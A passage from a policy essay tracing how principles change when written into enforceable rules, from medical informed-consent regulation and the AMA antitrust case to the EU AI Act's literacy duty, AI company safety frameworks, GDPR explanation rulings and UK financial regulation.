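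Congress held hearings, and the government turned the policy into regulations. In October 1973, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published a draft that included record-keeping duties and sanctions for institutions that failed to comply (DHEW, 1973). The final regulations of 30 May 1974 required every institution that sought the department's research money to have a review committee. They also defined informed consent and specified how to obtain it.

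These regulations gave subjects protection that no code had given them. A committee could stop an experiment before anyone was hurt, and an institution that ignored it could lose its funding. Nobody can know how many abuses this prevented, because researchers hid many of the earlier ones and we can't tell what they would have done without the regulations. But sustaining a study like Tuskegee for forty years with federal money would be much harder today, because researchers would have to lie to a committee as well as to the patients, or find a committee willing to approve the lie.

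The principle also came to cover more people. Moreno writes that Americans first applied it to prisoners and other oppressed people, then to all healthy volunteers, then to patients who could not benefit from an experiment, and finally to patients who might. He attributes this more to growing moral perception than to logic. The AMA did not endorse informed consent in ordinary treatment until 1981, seven years after the regulations on research. Enforceable rules did not stop the wider principle from developing, and they may have helped by getting doctors used to asking for consent.

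### The list and the signature

The Belmont Report, the best-known American statement of the principles behind research ethics, came after the regulations. Congress created a national commission in July 1974, and the commission produced the report in 1979. It names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, which requires that researchers give subjects information, that subjects understand it, and that their decision be voluntary.

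The information given to subjects was the easiest thing for the regulations to specify. In 1991, federal agencies adopted a shared version of the regulations, the Common Rule, which listed the basic elements of information that researchers must give each subject, such as the purpose, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. A revision added a ninth element (LeCompte and Young, 2020, *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form*). Researchers normally put these elements in a form for the subject to sign.

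| Text | What it required for consent | Who judged the consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Free choice, knowledge and understanding | Each researcher, as a personal duty |
| Pentagon policy, 1953 | The same, with a witnessed signature | Each researcher |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 | Consent, with more flexibility where research might help the patient | The doctor |
| Public Health Service policy, 1966 | Appropriate methods, with documentary evidence | A committee at the institution |
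| Common Rule, 1991 | A list of elements, normally in a signed form | A committee, called an institutional review board |
| Revised Common Rule, in effect from 2019 | A longer list, with the key information first | The same committee |

The review committee gave subjects an independent check that the Nuremberg Code had not provided. But the committee normally reviews the consent form weeks or months before any subject sees it, so it can judge whether the form is complete and clear, but not whether a particular person has understood it. Under the Code, the researcher had a personal duty to find that out. The regulations still require language that subjects can understand, but that requirement applies to the wording of the form, which is easier to inspect than a conversation.

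### What participants understand

Suppose a bus driver with high blood pressure joins a trial of a new drug. The trial randomly assigns the driver either the drug or a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The consent form explains this on page six of fourteen. The driver signs the last page believing that the doctor has chosen the new drug as the best treatment. The file would satisfy an inspector, but the driver has not consented under the Code's definition.

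*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood about informed consent.

| What participants needed to understand | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
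| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Some participants might get a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Over the 30 years that the studies covered, the proportion who understood did not rise.

Part of what looks like misunderstanding in these figures is forgetting, because some researchers tested participants immediately after the consent procedure and others years later. The questions also differed between studies, and trials may have become harder to explain. Still, if three decades of forms, committees and training had been aimed at comprehension, one would expect some improvement. A more recent review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients' understanding was limited.

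The results don't show that the rules reduced understanding. None of the men at Tuskegee could have said they were free to leave a study, because they did not know there was one. Three in four people knowing this is a large gain by comparison. The rules worked best at conveying the facts that protect people from being used against their will, and worst at conveying the scientific design, which a patient needs to know to judge whether a trial is a good idea.

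Forms have meanwhile become longer. *Sense and readability*, a study of information sheets written over ten years, found that they grew longer but not more complex. The study suggests that caution about risk may have been a cause, and cites earlier research in which people were less likely to read longer sheets and understood them less well. American forms often exceed 20 pages, according to *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information*. *Readability of health research informed consent forms* reports that the median form for a clinical trial in Tanzania had 2,246 words and the longest had 7,021.

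Guidelines often recommend writing consent forms for someone with eight years of schooling, but *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* cites a review that put the average form at 10.6 years. A required list of disclosures also tends to lengthen a form, because an institution can get into trouble for omitting a risk but rarely for describing it in a paragraph too long for most people to finish. This is the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers, except that consent forms usually do contain accurate information.

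For *Patient Partner Perspectives Regarding Ethically and Clinically Important Aspects of Trial Design*, researchers asked people about trials in kidney dialysis. Nearly all thought a 12-page consent form had limited use, and some expected patients to sign it without reading it. But several still wanted something in writing to refer to later, along with a conversation in which they could ask questions.

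The differing-answers test can distinguish between two hospitals that give the bus driver the same form. At one, a nurse asks the driver to describe the trial in their own words and, when the driver says the doctor picked the drug, explains it again. At the other, the nurse checks that the driver has initialled every page. Some hospital staff talk of "consenting" a patient, using the word to mean a procedure they carry out rather than a decision the patient makes.

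### The key information requirement

Since 21 January 2019, the revised Common Rule has required American consent forms to begin with a "concise and focused" presentation of the key information that would help someone decide whether to take part, organised "in a way that facilitates comprehension". According to *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?*, the aim was to stop researchers from burying what matters among pages of detail. The regulators did not list what this section must contain. They added an open legal standard to the existing list of rules and asked people to think about its purpose.

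In *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023) examined the forms from 102 federally funded trials that had started since the requirement took effect. They could readily identify a key information section in 76. These sections were short, averaging 1.3 pages, but their average reading level was 9.6 years of schooling, hardly better than the 10.0 for the complete forms. Still, more of the sections met the eight-year target: 42%, compared with 14% of the complete forms.

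One in five key information sections did not give the main reasons for joining the trial, and 14% did not give the main reasons against, although the section exists to help people weigh those reasons. None of the 76 used a picture. Forms with a key information section were also longer, at 12.6 pages against 9.9 for forms without one, but this may be because more of them came from drug trials, which have more to explain.

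Gelinas and colleagues studied the documents and did not test readers, so their results cannot show whether participants now understand more. They do show that an open legal standard will not automatically make people think about the purpose of a rule again. An advisory committee had published questions to help researchers choose the key information and warned against using them as a checklist. Many researchers apparently did think about their own study, since the topics varied with the type of trial, but others seem to have shortened their existing form.

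### Ethics review outside medicine

The committees were a response to medical experiments, but they soon had power over other research. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of federal regulation, compares the social sciences to Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, minor characters in *Hamlet* who get involved in other people's affairs and die as a result. Officials were thinking about drugs and surgery, and gave little thought to interviews.

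The Canadian sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who had served on a university ethics committee, called the result "ethics creep" in a 2004 article. He meant that ethics review was spreading to new kinds of research while more closely regulating the research it already covered. Haggerty argued that researchers were coming to equate following the committee's rules with being ethical, though they could do one without the other.

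In a hypothetical case, a historian wants to interview retired miners about a strike. The standard consent form promises to keep their names secret, but the miners are proud of what they did and want their names in the book. One refuses to sign anything because the company used signed papers against the men during the strike. A committee that insisted on the form would be protecting the miners from a risk they have considered and accepted, when respect for persons would mean asking them what they want.

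Haggerty's article draws on his experience of one committee and on published policies, so it cannot show how often this happens. Some interviews can also do harm, since a careless quotation can lead to someone losing a job. American regulators have also loosened review, with the revised Common Rule reducing the paperwork for low-risk studies and changing which research is exempt. The spread of review narrowed the principle mainly where committees carried medicine's procedures into other fields without asking what those procedures were for.

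### When other law changes the code

The American Medical Association (AMA) described its 1957 *Principles of Medical Ethics* as "not laws but standards" of conduct. The principles required doctors to respect human dignity, but also prohibited them from soliciting patients or accepting terms of work that might impair their medical judgement. In its official interpretations, the AMA used these prohibitions to restrict advertising and contracts with organisations such as prepaid health plans.

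Until 1975, many lawyers believed that US competition law did not apply to the learned professions. In June that year the Supreme Court ruled that it did, in a case about lawyers' fees, and in December the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against the AMA. According to its own history of the case, the FTC found that the AMA's ban on advertising had kept truthful information about prices and services from patients. New health plans suffered most, because they needed to advertise to people who had never heard of them.

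The AMA answered that its guidelines were only advisory and that it had taken no formal action on such matters since 1955. Bonsal (1980), writing for a divided appeals court in *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected this defence and treated the code as an agreement among competitors. The AMA had expected state and local medical societies to enforce the restrictions and had told them how. Since doctors generally had reason to comply with their profession's norms, the societies could restrain competition together even if the AMA never punished anyone itself.

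The commission's order required the AMA to stop restricting truthful advertising and many kinds of contract, and to expel for a year any local society that continued. The AMA could still adopt reasonable guidelines against deceptive advertising and against pressing vulnerable patients. The court widened this exception to cover claims that the AMA "reasonably believes" to be deceptive. In 1982 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the lower court's decision standing.

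By then the AMA had replaced its code with new principles, adopted in July 1980, that left out the ban on solicitation and required doctors to deal "honestly" with patients and colleagues. The appeals court called the new language "general and imprecise". One judge dissented, arguing that the AMA had begun to revise its rules before the complaint and had already abandoned the practices at issue. The AMA's lawyer also told the Supreme Court that it had permitted useful advertising since the spring of 1976. Even on that account, the revision came after the ruling on lawyers' fees, so the AMA was responding to competition law whether or not it needed the commission's order.

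Medical ethics probably lost little of value. In one study, FTC economists found lower prices and about the same quality in cities where some optometrists advertised. The AMA had presented its restriction as a protection for patients, but it suited established doctors. However, competition law judges restrictions by their effect on the market, so it could also have removed one that doctors had adopted for good reasons. The FTC has said that the law does not prevent self-regulation that benefits consumers, but the commission and the courts decide what counts as a benefit.

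AI companies could face the same difficulty. One company can decide on its own not to sell emotion recognition. If five competitors agree not to sell it and punish any member that does, their ethical code is more effective, but they may also be forming a cartel. A legislature can impose the same ban without that problem, as the EU did for workplaces and schools.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI charters borrow their principles from medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Their profession has a long history of working out what good conduct requires. It also has tested methods for turning principles into practice, and it can hold its members to account, for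 example by taking away their licences.

The contrast between medicine and AI development is fair for a family doctor with a patient, but it overstates how different medical research is. A doctor who runs an experiment wants the patient to do well and also wants a result to publish. Southam and the doctors at Tuskegee belonged to a profession with a common aim and an ancient oath, and many of their colleagues cited that tradition as a reason they did not need the Nuremberg Code. Medical researchers in 1960, like AI developers today, had something to gain from the people they affected and could sincerely think of themselves as helping.

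The remedy that research adopted for this conflict of interest would therefore also suit AI. Since 1966, someone without a stake in a research project has had to review it in advance. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system assesses its own product in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. Review board members usually work for the same institution as the researcher, so they are not fully independent either, but they can refuse to approve a project. An engineer who carries out an internal assessment at the CV company may not have that power.

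Beecher's career strengthens Mittelstadt's point about professional history. Beecher could expose unethical experiments because doctors published their methods and he knew enough to recognise what was missing. AI companies publish much less about how they test hiring or exam software, and a developer who speaks out has no profession to turn to for support. The lack of licences for developers matters less, because the AI Act fines companies, which decide what to build, and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent the medical abuses of the 1950s and 1960s.

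Medical consent does not transfer well to AI. A patient can usually decline to join a trial and still get treatment, but someone who refuses to have software read their CV may have to give up their chance at the job. People also cannot easily consent to a system that mainly affects others.

Consent research is more useful for the duty to explain. The roofer with a notice about "segment 14" and the bus driver with the 14-page form have both received accurate information that they cannot use. Medicine had its consent rule for decades before anyone could show that understanding was not improving. Authorities that enforce the right to an explanation under Article 86 could avoid that delay by testing from the start whether people understand the explanations. They could give the explanations to fifty rejected applicants, ask each of them why the software turned them down, and count how many answer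 correctly.

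## Promises that weaken when they become enforceable

The rules on medical consent fell short in use, but a principle can lose content earlier, while people are drafting the enforceable text. A builder might promise a neighbour to finish a wall by Friday. If the neighbour asks for this in writing, with €200 off the price for each day of delay, the builder will probably write "within three weeks, weather permitting". This is a weaker promise, even though the builder may work just as fast.

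The EU's duty on AI literacy is unusually well documented because most of the negotiating texts are available. Unlike the builder's promise, the duty applies to companies rather than to the legislators who wrote it. The legislators softened it six days before authorities could start enforcing it.

### From "a sufficient level" to "support"

The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the harm those systems can do. The idea was originally about educating the public. In an opinion on the draft Act, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (2022) proposed a recital calling for education and training to accompany the law, partly because of the digital divide.

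Parliament's June 2023 text, on EUR-Lex, turned this into an article. The EU and its member states would promote literacy across sectors, with the aim of "democratic control" of AI systems, and companies would take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" among their staff. A level was sufficient if it helped companies comply with the Act, so even this ambitious version judged people's understanding partly by its use for compliance. The 2024 Act kept the duty on companies, but it left out the explanation of "sufficient" and moved democratic control to a recital.

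| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Companies that provide or use AI | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy |
| AI Act, 2024 | The same companies | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level |
| Commission, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level |
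| Council, March 2026 | The Commission and member states | The same, within companies' "respective roles and responsibilities" |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Companies | Take measures to "support the improvement" of literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| Final text, July 2026 | Companies | Take measures to "support the development" of literacy, with no guaranteed level |

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) kept the demanding phrase "sufficient level" but removed companies' obligation to reach it. In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies objected, recommending that companies keep the duty and that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). By March the article had become a central point of contention, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026).

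The governments in the Council sided with the Commission, while Parliament insisted on a binding duty. But the amendment that kept the duty also lowered its aim from ensuring a level to supporting an improvement. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a press release of 26 March, reports that members adopted their position on the whole package by 569 votes to 45. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the final text follows Parliament's almost word for word.

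Lawyers describe the result differently depending on what they compare it with. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts it with a purely voluntary model and calls it an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Lewis Silkin comp
ares it with the 2024 text and calls it a relaxation. Both descriptions are right, since companies still have a legal duty but a less demanding one.

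### Dilution or honesty

Suppose a housing association uses an AI system to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Its receptionists take a 20-minute online course about AI in general. One still believes the urgency score takes disability into account, so leaves a wheelchair user's request about a broken lift at the bottom of the list.

Under the 2024 wording, an authority could have asked whether the receptionists knew enough for this job and, if not, whether the association had done its best. The association can now reply that the course supported the development of literacy, which is true of almost any course. The authority can still argue that the course was inadequate, because the article requires companies to consider the context in which staff use a system and the people it affects, and a general course ignores both. But the dispute would then be about the course rather than what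 the receptionists needed to know.

There is a good case for the new sentence that companies need not guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual. No employer can guarantee what an employee understands, any more than a consent form can guarantee what a patient does. An employer who had to guarantee understanding would probably introduce a short quiz and file the results, and the quiz would then define literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as a pragmatic recalibration and stresses that the duty remains mandatory. (AI Campus, a German training platform, offers free courses that help companies comply, so it had reason to want the duty to survive.)

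However, the 2024 text had never required a guarantee. It required companies to "take measures" "to their best extent". The European Commission had also already published *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers that Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* dates to May 2025. It said that companies did not have to measure what employees knew or obtain a certificate, that an internal record of training was enough, and that the Commission's AI Office would impose no "strict requirements". But it also said that just telling staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and that employees who used ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn about hallucination, its tendency to make things up.

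The official reasons for the change leave out this flexibility. Recital 8 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) describes the old article as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy", without the qualifiers, and argues that "stringent obligations" would not suit every company. It also refers to data on the burden for smaller businesses but gives no figures. The Commission's draft of the recital, shown in the table in the *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2026), also called the old duty ineffective. The final recital omits that claim, which would have been hard to support because no authority had yet enforced the duty.

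The amendment therefore clarifies the duty but also weakens it. Legislators could have required companies to aim for a sufficient level without having to guarantee it for each person. That would have been just as realistic, and an authority could still have asked whether the receptionists knew enough. In practice the loss may be small, because the Commission's guidance was already lenient. From December 2027, companies that use high-risk systems will also have a separate duty to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

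The negotiators also dropped a proposed duty on their own institutions. Parliament's March 2026 position would have required the Commission and the member states to encourage and support AI literacy "in society and among the general population". Under the final article, they only have to support companies' efforts. Neither that duty nor the companies' own covers the tenant with the broken lift, who might have liked to know how the system ranks requests. The governments and the Commission had an obvious interest in avoiding an open-ended task, but the negotiating table does not record why the broader duty was dropped.

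Other parts of the same regulation became firmer. The Commission had proposed letting companies use sensitive data to look for bias where this was "necessary", but Parliament and the Council both changed this to "strictly necessary". The Commission had also wanted to give providers of existing AI systems an extra six months to start marking the content their systems generate, and the negotiators cut this to four. Legislators were evidently willing to ask more of companies where they saw a specific danger, even in a law meant to simplify companies' obligations.

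### Optional risks in the code of practice

The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote a code of practice on how to do this, publishing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, so everyone involved expected its wording to matter.

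Early work on the code counted large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess. The compulsory list in the third draft contained four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. The draft put discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights on a second list, for companies to consider.

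Google and Meta had publicly criticised the drafts as too demanding. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the large model makers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was making its compulsory requirements optional. Better access gave companies a chance to press for the change, but it does not prove that they caused it.

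The drafters also had a legal argument for the shorter list. Under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model probably cannot help anyone design a pathogen, but it can reject job applicants because of their surnames just as a new one can. The argument is weaker for discrimination that becomes possible only because millions of people rely on the same powerful model.

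The final code partly reversed the change. It kept the four compulsory risks, but signatories must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic, but it must examine the question and give reasons. The principle is narrower than in the Act's definition but broader than in the third draft.

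### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

The builder's situation is closest to that of AI companies that publish their own safety frameworks. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance, but nobody could fine them for breaking either promise.

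California changed this with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models (roughly, the most powerful ones) must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law lists topics that a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide what to promise. A company that promises to stop training under certain conditions can therefore break the law by continuing to train, while a competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" faces little risk of a penalty.

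New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law drops this prohibition and relies on published frameworks, much as California's does. It takes effect in January 2027.

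The dates and the companies' stated reasons do not support the idea that these laws led companies to weaken their frameworks. OpenAI made its best-known changes in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Its earlier framework had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. The new one dropped that category and left persuasion to other company policies. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

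Anthropic's change came after the California law. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to pause on its own, and began to distinguish between what it would do itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. Its stated reasons were that competitors would carry on regardless, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the science of measuring these risks was less clear than it had hoped. It did not cite the risk of a fine. It had published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

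A company that puts its enforceable promises in a compliance document can keep ambitious aims in a separate voluntary policy. This could help its principles survive, but staff and outsiders may learn to take only the compliance document seriously, which would weaken the principles.

Google DeepMind broadened its framework during the same period. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it tests for, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. DeepMind also extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. The two companies had access to much the same research and faced the same prospect of regulation, so neither factor can fully explain why they moved in opposite directions on manipulation.

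SB 53 did make existing promises firmer in one respect. Before 2026, a company could quietly ignore its own framework or rewrite it without explanation. Now it must keep its promises or change them openly, which makes even a modest promise worth more to the public.

### Colorado's duty of care

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI systems. It would have required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This open legal standard was close to the principle of fairness itself. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but expressed reservations about its effect on the technology industry and asked legislators to improve it before it applied.

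The duty of reasonable care never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when they use automated technology in such decisions, explain unfavourable outcomes, and let people correct errors and ask for human review. As of December 2026, no part of the original duty remains, although ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

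The new law may be more useful in some ways to a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software. A tenant can more easily use a right to an explanation and a review than a general duty that only the attorney general could have enforced. But the 2024 law would have required the landlord to look for discrimination before anyone complained. A landlord can now send every notice on time without checking whether the software rejects some groups more often than others. A set of procedures has replaced a duty concerned with the result, and no court got to decide what reasonable care meant.

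### How to tell the explanations apart

Fear of liability, competition, political pressure and better knowledge could each lead authors to put less into a text. These causes often act together, but each should leave different evidence.

If liability is the main cause, we would expect companies to weaken the promises that an authority can enforce and leave their voluntary ones alone. SB 53 may offer a way to test this, because it requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. Researchers could compare how frameworks changed from before the law passed to after it, at companies just above that limit and at companies well below it. The result would be uncertain because there are so few companies. Early drafts with lawyers' comments would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

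If competition drives the changes, they should follow rivals' decisions, including in places where no law applies. OpenAI's clause about competitors is direct evidence that it had them in mind, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason. These statements deserve some weight, though a company might rather blame its rivals than admit that it no longer wants to keep a burdensome promise.

Political pressure best explains the change to the literacy duty. The Council of the European Union traces the whole package to a request by EU leaders in October 2024 for action on two reports about the single market and European competitiveness. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) says the industry association had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. This is evidence of general pressure for simpler rules, but it does not show that anyone in industry asked for this change to Article 4. In Colorado,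 the pressure came from the governor and the technology industry, and in December 2025 President Trump criticised the state's law in an executive order.

Better knowledge is the most respectable explanation for such changes, and the easiest to claim. If it were the main cause, the drafters should be able to say what they had learned, and their changes should sometimes make a text stricter. Google DeepMind's additions fit this pattern, but the literacy amendment fits it poorly. Its drafters could have waited a year, let authorities enforce the 2024 wording, and then compared what staff knew at companies that had trained them well and at other companies.

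## When enforceable text keeps or strengthens a principle

Legislators softened the AI literacy duty before any court had interpreted "a sufficient level". An equally vague phrase in EU data protection law, "meaningful information about the logic involved", stayed in force long enough for judges to interpret it, and they decided that it requires a good deal.

### What "meaningful information" came to mean

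Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a company makes about someone solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

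Companies could have escaped these duties by arguing about who made the decision. A credit agency can say that it only calculates a score, while the lender that bought it says that its own staff decide. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed much of this loophole. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. But the judges did not settle how much the person was entitled to know, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes.

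The CJEU gave the answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator had refused CK the contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already told her enough.

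CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna judges thought the agency should give her its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores covering a year, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

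The Court reached this reading partly by considering the purpose of the information. People cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the Court found that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". It also compared translations of the GDPR, some of which use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant" than to "meaningful". It treated these meanings as complementary rather than picking the least demanding one.

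A company that withholds information as a trade secret must now show it to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

A charter that promises transparency would let the roofer's bank decide for itself that "segment 14" was a clear enough explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet did with "equal weighting". Under the GDPR, the roofer could demand to be told that the model had treated the quiet winter months as a warning sign, and perhaps whether steadier income would have changed the outcome. If the bank refused to explain further, someone outside the bank would decide whether its answer was good enough.

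The roofer might still have trouble because, according to the notice, an employee reviewed the result. If that employee really considered the application, the decision was not solely automated and these rights may not apply. If the employee approves whatever the score suggests, the SCHUFA ruling makes the roofer's case much stronger.

CK also waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, after which the case returned to Vienna. Few people would go to that trouble over a €10 contract, but others can now rely on the judgment without repeating the dispute. The judgment concerns the GDPR, but courts will probably consult it when they interpret Article 86 of the AI Act, which also requires "meaningful" explanations.

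### Principles that a regulator can enforce

In 2011 British banks argued in court that once a regulator has written detailed rules, firms no longer have to follow the principle behind them. The banks had sold payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if, for example, the borrower can't work. Their regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had detailed rules on selling insurance and 11 general Principles, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly and give "due regard" to their interests.

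In August 2010, after tens of thousands of complaints, the FSA told firms to apply both the rules and the Principles when they decided whom to compensate. The banks' association challenged this in the High Court. According to the judgment, *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), the rules required sellers to provide a written summary of the policy and to tell the customer that it was important to read it, but did not cover the rest of the conversation. A seller could spend ten minutes on the advantages of a policy, never mention that a customer who repaid the loan early would get back less than a proportionate share of the premium, and then hand over a summary that met every requirement. An FSA official said that no detailed rule specifically prohibited selling a policy to someone who could never claim on it, even if the seller knew this.

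The banks objected on grounds of legal certainty. The FSA had consulted the industry, weighed costs and benefits, and written down what fairness required in insurance sales. Firms had trained staff and designed procedures to follow those rules. The banks argued that if the FSA could later find that following the rules had not been enough, firms could no longer rely on them and the consultation had been pointless. The objection was stronger because the compensation concerned sales that firms had already made.

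The judge, Duncan Ouseley, rejected the argument and described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The FSA had long warned firms in its handbook that the rules did not cover everything the Principles required, so firms could not have expected the rules to be their only obligations. The industry had not wanted a complete code, which would also have been easier to get around.

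Firms also had some protection. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a rule, and under its own guidance it had to prove that a firm was at fault. The Financial Ombudsman, who decides individual complaints by what is "fair and reasonable", has more freedom. But Ouseley held that the ombudsman must give adequate reasons for finding against a firm that had followed the rules.

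These replies only partly answer the objection. The banks knew they had to treat customers fairly, but they may not have known that this included explaining refund terms aloud. Still, a seller who had asked what the customer needed to know would probably have mentioned those terms. The uncertainty most hurt firms that had treated the rules as a complete list.

The banks accepted the judgment. The FSA said at the time that there had been more than 1.5 million complaints. The Principles had applied to insurance sales since 2005 without preventing bad selling, but they let the regulator and the ombudsman insist on compensation that the detailed rules might not have supported.

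The FSA could fine a firm for breaking a Principle, but customers could not sue over it. When the FSA turned the duty to communicate clearly into a rule that customers could sue over, it required firms only to "take reasonable steps". Ouseley accepted that the FSA had added this qualification because customers could sue. The rule was therefore weaker than the Principle, but the FSA kept both in force.

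The Financial Conduct Authority, which replaced the FSA, went further with its Consumer Duty. Since July 2023, firms have had to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" who buy or renew products on sale. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, monitor the results their customers get and, where appropriate, test whether customers understand what they are told. A bank can no longer assume that a clear leaflet fulfils its duty if it has evidence that customers misread it. As with the earlier Principles, customers cannot sue over a breach.

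The Consumer Duty makes it harder in one way for firms to be certain what is required of them, because they have to predict what the regulator will consider a good outcome. The regulator has published long guidance to help, but firms could treat it as a checklist. A UK government paper on the choice between goals and rules found that regulators rarely use either in a pure form, and that little empirical work compares the two.

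### Thirty-one outcome standards and a thousand rules

One of the few comparisons concerns nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 "outcome standards", which were really open legal standards. They required, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home have a homelike environment. Most American inspectors were checking more than a thousand federal and state rules. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite tested which system inspectors applied more consistently. They had expected the Australian system to do badly, and were rather embarrassed by it when they talked to American regulators.

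The Braithwaites sampled 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. While the official team of two or three inspectors visited a home, a senior nurse inspected it independently. The team and the nurse each rated the home on all 31 outcome standards as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and they could not discuss their ratings until both had finished. The Braithwaites compared the results with earlier American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

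| Where | Homes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 50 | Reliability of 0.93 for the total scores, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 | State and federal teams agreed on 8% of the 437 faults cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |
| Tennessee | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

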